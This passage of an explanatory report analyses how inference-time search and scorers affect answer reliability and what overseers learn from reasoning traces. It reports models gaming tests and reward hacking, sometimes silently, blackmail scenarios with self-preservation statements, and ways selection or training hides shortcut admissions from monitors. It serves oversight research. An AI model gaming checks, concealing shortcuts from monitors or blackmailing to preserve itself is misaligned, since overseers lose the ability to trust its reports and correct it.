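Stronger models also reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. On these questions, the reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary problems because of how the team chose the questions.

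Mang and colleagues' remedy is to score the whole solution against a rubric written for the particular problem, which might require the solution to check that a divisor isn't zero. Training with this score instead of final-answer rewards raised coverage with sound reasoning from 26.7% to 62.6% and cut the number of miracle steps from 175 to 50. Coverage by final answer alone was still 21.3 points higher than coverage with sound reasoning. The solutions also became longer and contained more small mistakes that did not affect the answer (118 against 67). They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the rubrics and dropped problems that it answered wrongly, so the method depends on a stronger model that can already solve the problem.

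### Programs that pass incomplete tests

In programming, a false positive is a program that passes the available tests but is wrong. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied a simple form of search that generates programs until one passes. They accepted programs using the original tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, then checked which accepted programs were right using much larger test suites.

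One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also rounded every number down to a whole number. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the function passed.

Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts are right, that every right program passes the tests, and that 10% of wrong programs pass too. Of 100 attempts, 20 are right and pass, and 8 of the 80 wrong ones also pass. As in Agrawal and colleagues' limit for best-of-n, the chance that an accepted program is right is

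0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.20 / 0.28 ≈ 71%

Each attempt is independent, so a program that passes is equally likely to be correct whether it is the first attempt or the hundredth. More attempts only raise the chance that some program passes, which is 1 − 0.72ⁿ after n attempts because each attempt has a 0.72 chance of failing. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that the overall chance of returning a correct program is the chance that some program passes multiplied by the chance that a passing program is correct.

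| Attempts allowed | At least one right program exists | Search returns a right program | Search returns a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% | 28% |
| 20 | 99% | 71% | 29% |

Accuracy levels off here, whereas it can fall when best-of-n over-optimises a reward model. The ceiling would rise to 96% with better tests that passed only 1% of wrong programs. With the original tests and a weaker model that got only 2% of attempts right, it would fall to 17%.

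A weak model cannot always match a stronger one by making more attempts. If the stronger model writes a correct program 80% of the time on its first attempt, a model whose accuracy cannot exceed 71% will never match it, however many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited resampling.

They also found that weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that on HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. These results are compatible because the first is a share of accepted programs and the second is a share of wrong programs. If the weak model were right 5% of the time and the strong one 85%, then at those pass rates 22% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, but only 5% of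 the strong model's. A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler and harder for tests to catch, but it makes far fewer of them.

### Why later successes are less reliable

The 71% figure stays constant because the example has a single task. Over a set of tasks, the easy ones drop out early and leave the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. This effect can be calculated from Stroebl and colleagues' figures for Llama-3.1-8B. They classed 58% of the HumanEval tasks as easy and 42% as hard. The model's attempts were right 87% of the time on the easy tasks and 13% of the time on the hard ones, and 25% of wrong programs passed the tests.

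| Attempt | Tasks still unsolved before it | Chance that a program accepted on this attempt is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 42% |

With unlimited attempts, the search would return a correct program for 72% of tasks and a wrong one for the other 28%. If it stopped after one attempt, it would return a correct program for 56% of tasks, a wrong one for 11%, and none for the rest.

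On these figures, a second attempt is worthwhile only if a wrong program does less than 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. If it does more than about five times as much harm, even the first attempt isn't worth making. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested.

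The models also followed style instructions less often in false positives, the programs that passed only the original tests, than in correct programs. These instructions covered variable names, line length and comments, which no test measured.

### Judges that read whole solutions

A mathematical proof often has no final answer to check, so a scorer has to read the argument. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains more than 5,000 proofs written by language models and graded by human experts. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), the experts judged 43% of the proofs correct, and a model's accuracy on final answers poorly predicted whether its proofs were valid. The best model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded 85.4% of proofs correctly, compared with 90.4% for a human.

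A judge that checks proofs is less useful on hard problems, where fewer of the proofs are correct. Suppose it is wrong about 14.6% of correct proofs and 14.6% of incorrect ones. If 43% of the proofs are correct, 82% of those it accepts will be correct. If only 5% are correct, that share drops to 24%, and generating more proofs won't raise it.

Selecting among several proofs still helps. When o4-mini wrote eight proofs per problem and compared them in pairs over several rounds, choosing the top-rated proof raised its accuracy by 17%. *The Open Proof Corpus* found these pairwise tournaments better than scoring each proof separately. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) found neither method clearly better, and averaging more than about 32 judgements per proof brought no further improvement.

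Errors that judges share probably limit the benefit of taking more judgements. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* analysed data in which a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single judgement raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA's science questions, where the judges shared fewer errors, using nine judgements improved the final accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

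Evidence on cheaper judges is mixed. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) rejected several cheaper judges because they were inaccurate or favoured proofs from certain models. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap judges matched leading models on pass-or-fail grades at 1% to 10% of the cost, though the best judge varied between benchmarks. Unanimous votes made acceptances more reliable, while majority votes missed fewer correct proofs. Unanimity is usually better for resampling, because another attempt can replace a rejected proof but cannot undo a wrong acceptance.

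### What formal proof checking removes and what it leaves

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean that lets a program check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The checker rejects a proof with a skipped step, an unjustified assumption or a miscalculation. In the resampling formula, the share of wrong proofs that pass is therefore zero, so the ceiling is 100% and the success rate equals coverage. A model that proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance within 5,000.

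A proof checker does not make a hard theorem easier for the model to prove. The checker can also run out of time on a valid proof and reject it, but Stroebl and colleagues regard such rejections as a minor problem.

Formal checking also doesn't establish that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. In 2025, Wang and colleagues called translating problems into formal statements a significant challenge that limited the use of formal checking. A small slip in translation can change the theorem. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. If a translation accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and the checker will correctly accept the proof.

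Search makes errors in translating a problem into a formal statement more important when those errors make the statement easier to prove. Suppose that 5% of a set of formal statements contain an error that makes them trivial, and that a model can prove 10% of the rest. About a third of the theorems it proves will be faulty translations (0.05 out of 0.145). Someone who understands the original problem can find these by reading the statements, which are usually much shorter than the proofs.

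The checker also verifies only the formal proof, which a model may find by trial and error. A reasoning trace or plain-language explanation that accompanies a valid proof can therefore still contain any of the four kinds of error that Wang and colleagues' annotators found.

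## What an overseer learns from a selected reasoning trace

An overseer is a person or program that checks what a model is doing. The model's reasoning traces may show the overseer that the model took a forbidden shortcut or followed a misleading hint. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well one can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Typically, one AI agent reviews another's actions and reasoning text, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

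Traces often contain information that answers leave out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open reasoning models by giving them misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a trace acknowledged a hint's influence, a monitor reading only the final answer would have missed it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out that a monitor that checks only conclusions also misses errors in the reasoning behind correct answers.

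With inference-time search, an overseer who sees only the returned trace sees only what the scorer preferred.

### One trace out of sixteen

Suppose that a model writes programs, and that 4% of its traces openly mention a shortcut, such as recognising the test cases instead of solving the task. The system draws 16 independent traces per task, and its scorer ranks any trace that mentions the shortcut last. An overseer who reads all 16 finds at least one mention with a probability of

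1 − 0.96¹⁶ ≈ 0.48

The chosen trace mentions the shortcut only if all 16 traces do, which has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²³. Over 1,000 tasks, an overseer would expect to find about 40 mentions by reading one random trace per task, and none by reading the chosen traces.

The effect is still large with a milder scorer. If scores are normally distributed and mentioning the shortcut lowers a trace's score by one standard deviation on average, the chosen trace mentions it about 0.5% of the time. If the scorer instead ranked traces that mention the shortcut above all others, the chosen trace would mention it 48% of the time, and the overseer would greatly overestimate how often the model considers it.

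### How typical the chosen trace is

Even without search, a single trace can be misleading. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a reasoning model can write many different traces for one prompt, so understanding its behaviour requires a sample of them. They studied a scenario in which models threaten to expose a person's affair. For each of four models, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 new continuations from each sentence.

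Some traces contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem to explain the models' blackmail. When researchers resampled the text until these statements no longer appeared, which took about one to four attempts, the models' decisions barely changed. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A scorer that rewards clearly stated motives could favour traces with self-preservation statements, making this misleading explanation more common.

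Selecting individual steps can also change what the model decides. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues sampled possible next sentences, kept those that expressed a chosen idea, such as doubt or an ethical concern, and let the model continue. For some ideas, this eliminated blackmail. Inserting handwritten sentences had little effect, apparently because they fit the surrounding reasoning less well.

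Step-level search makes similar choices, but based on a score rather than a chosen meaning. The finished trace may read naturally and contain only text the model wrote, even if the model would usually have decided differently without the search.

When a system chooses its answer by majority vote, no single trace accounts for the result. The system can display one of the traces that reached the winning answer, but that answer won because other traces also reached it, perhaps through different reasoning.

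### What discarded traces can reveal

Discarded traces can contain open admissions, as in the shortcut example, and together they can reveal patterns that no single trace shows. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint favouring a wrong answer. They ran each version 100 times and studied 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with the hint, which suggests that the model reconsidered less.

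Researchers also took reasoning traces that were produced with a hint but never mentioned it, copied part of each into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue from there. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had apparently biased many small choices, which an overseer could easily miss when reading one trace. Hinted traces also used "Wait" less often, but a scorer that penalizes backtracking could produce a similar pattern even without a hint.

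Sixteen traces provide less evidence if they share text. Suppose a step-level search keeps continuations of only two independent openings, and any mention of the shortcut comes in the opening. The chance of finding a mention is then 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, instead of the 48% for sixteen independent traces. Step-level search also abandons traces before they finish, so an admission that would have come later never appears.

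Reading every trace does not reveal influences that the model never writes about. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of cases where a hint influenced the model. This limit may become more important as models do more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without a written trace to improvements in the base model's predictions and some changes in architecture.

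### When the scorer reads the trace

Unlike a test suite, a process reward model can score one description of an action higher than another. But selecting traces with a test suite can still make shortcuts more common in the chosen traces if shortcuts help programs pass.

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 10% of its traces, and mentions the shortcut in nine tenths of those but not in the rest. The next table shows what best-of-16 returns under different scorers.

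| How the scorer ranks traces | Chosen trace takes a shortcut openly | Chosen trace takes a shortcut silently |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 9% | 1% |
| Open shortcuts last, silent ones the same as honest work | Almost never | 1.1% |
| Open shortcuts last, silent ones first | Almost never | 15% |
| All shortcuts first | 73% | 8% |

The second scorer improves the output by reducing shortcuts from 10% to 1.1%. The third raises the rate to 15%, and could result from combining a test suite that shortcuts always pass with a verifier that penalises admissions. The chosen traces look equally clean in both cases, so an overseer can't tell from the absence of admissions whether the scorer is removing shortcuts or only mentions of them.

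The last scorer could be a test suite that shortcuts pass more reliably than honest work does. This makes the problem worse but also easier to notice, because most of the selected traces state that the model took a shortcut.

### Trace length and what a monitor can detect

Search can shorten or lengthen traces, which may affect how much a monitor can learn from them. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) found that longer traces tend to be more monitorable, according to *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026). This may not hold when the change in length comes from a scorer rather than from a harder problem or a larger reasoning budget.

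*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of training models to write shorter traces. It tested three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and three training methods. ThinkPrune cuts traces off at a fixed limit, L1 trains the model to follow a target length given in the prompt, and a group length penalty rewards correct traces for being shorter than others for the same problem.

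To test monitorability, researchers added a cue that could influence the model's answer and asked a second model, the monitor, to detect the cue's influence from the trace alone. Their score combines how often the monitor detects real influence with how often it avoids false alarms. When the cue was information about a user's views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still tended to begin by summarising the user's profile and relating the answer to it.

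The result was different on medical questions, where the cue was a sentence naming a wrong option as the most common diagnosis or the one most colleagues chose. The score fell by 0.1 or less for most of the trained models, but L1 with a target of 512 tokens lowered it by more than 0.2 for all three models. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The shortened traces hid the cue in two ways. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, the share of traces that the monitor judged to have ignored the cue rose from 6% to 40%. For Qwen3-4B, the share that mentioned the cue only as agreeing with the model's own clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%.

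These losses were more closely related to how much training had shortened a model's traces than to the number of tokens alone. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 against Qwen3-8B's 0.83.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness by testing whether a trace helped other models predict the original model's answers to related questions. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the trace provides. If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the trace and 80% with it, the score is a third, because they gained 10 of a possible 30 percentage points. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training setting. But a group length penalty that shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% raised the score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

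Most of the losses came from less consistent answers. If a model gives its most common answer to a question only 60% of the time, no trace can help a predictor exceed 60% accuracy on that question. Changes in consistency correlated with changes in faithfulness at 0.87, compared with 0.46 for changes in length.

Search could make a system's answers more consistent and therefore easier to predict. If a model reaches one of two possible answers in 60% of its traces, a majority vote over 15 independent traces would return that answer about 79% of the time. The displayed trace would still describe only one of the 15 attempts.

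Selecting a short trace also differs from training a model to write one. In Hassid and colleagues' tests, the shortest of 20 traces was 31% to 48% shorter than a random one, while the largest losses on the medical questions came with heavier compression. How often the selected trace acknowledges a cue depends on how much length the acknowledgement adds. Suppose half of a model's traces acknowledge a cue, length otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 150 tokens, and the system returns the shortest of 16. The returned trace contains the acknowledgement about 44% of the time if it adds 20 tokens, and about 14% of the time if it adds 150.

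Padding probably helps a monitor much less than extra reasoning does. For example, the repeated endings that PRM-guided search produced added no information about how the model had reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures that could test this: legibility, which is how easily a person can follow a trace, and coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reproduce the output. Repetition would make a trace longer without improving its coverage.

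Direct evidence on search appears to be missing. Lewis-Lim and colleagues changed the models by training, so their results don't show what happens when a scorer selects among an unchanged model's traces. A direct test could draw many traces for prompts with known cues, apply several scorers, and give a monitor both the chosen traces and random ones. It should measure both how often the cue changes the returned answer and how often the trace reveals it, because selection can affect both rates.

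### When training penalises the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model was trained against the wording of its traces. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

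During the run, words related to reward hacking (gaming the training reward) became 61% less frequent. But solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the penalty, which supports Google's conclusion that penalizing the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

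The 61% fall in wording probably overstates the decline in open hacking. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, open hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while silent ones would have risen from 11 to 46. This is a rough estimate because the measures may count different things, but it shows why a count of suspicious words is a poor measure of behaviour. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) notes earlier work in which a monitored score fell while the behaviour persisted.

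Selection can hide admissions more completely than this training run did. With the second scorer in the table above, the share of returned shortcuts with no admission in the trace rises from 10% to almost 100%. Selection does not change the model, so if an overseer draws new traces without the scorer, 9% of them will still contain an admitted shortcut.

Training changes the model, so drawing more samples afterward does not restore the original rate of admissions. Training can also make a kind of trace common that the original model almost never produced, whereas best-of-n can raise a trace's probability by at most a factor of n. Selection without training is therefore easier to undo, as long as someone can still sample from the model without the scorer.

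This difference disappears if developers fine-tune the model on the selected traces. The model would then learn from examples with few admissions, and its unselected traces could come to resemble them. This can happen even if developers keep the scorer out of reinforcement learning but use it to choose data for later training.

### What developers could record and disclose

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, distinguishes three uses of oversight: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents. Search creates different needs for each of these uses.

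Auditors need to know how the model usually behaves, so developers could save one trace per question, chosen at random before scoring. If 4% of traces mention a shortcut, a sample of 100 has a 98% chance of including at least one that does. Sampling only from the discarded traces would slightly overstate the rate, because it excludes the trace the scorer selected, which doesn't mention a shortcut.

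When search samples 16 traces and selects one, a deployed monitor mainly needs to read the trace behind the action the system is about to take. Reading the other 15 could reveal a problem with the model, but it would also produce more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent traces, independently of each other, it will flag at least one of 16 innocent traces about 15% of the time.

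An investigator may need the full record of a run, including the unfinished traces, their scores, where the search dropped each trace, and the versions of the model and scorer. Sampling new traces later can show what the model tends to do, but not what it wrote in that run.

Storing the text is fairly cheap. At about 4 bytes per token, 16 traces of 10,000 tokens take up 640 kilobytes, so a service that answers a million such questions a day would produce 640 gigabytes of text before compression. Having a monitor process all 160 billion tokens a day would cost far more. Traces can also contain users' private information, so keeping more of them increases the harm from a leak.

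Developers have other reasons not to share traces. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that competitors could use traces to train their own models, and that traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The paper therefore recommends giving raw traces only to qualified third parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. One precedent is a pilot risk assessment in which developers shared raw traces with the evaluator METR.

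Ordinary customers may receive only a summary of a model's reasoning trace. In the tests for *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, the interface for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models returned summarised traces, so the monitor could read only those. If a system both selects a trace and summarises it, an outside monitor can see an admission only if the selected trace contains it and the summary keeps it.

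Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five indicators: outside access to traces and details of the model's architecture, the readability of traces, their faithfulness, how often monitors detect harmful behaviour, and how much access to traces improves detection. In their audit, they found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each fully disclosed the fifth indicator and partly disclosed the other four.

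None of the five indicators specifically covers search. A developer could give evaluators raw, unsummarised traces that a scorer had already selected, and the evaluators might mistake them for a normal sample. To interpret the traces, evaluators would need to know how many the system sampled, whether it pruned any before they finished, what input the scorer received, and whether the selected traces were later used for training. Developers could include most of this in the reports they already publish with new models, without revealing the traces or the details of the scorer.
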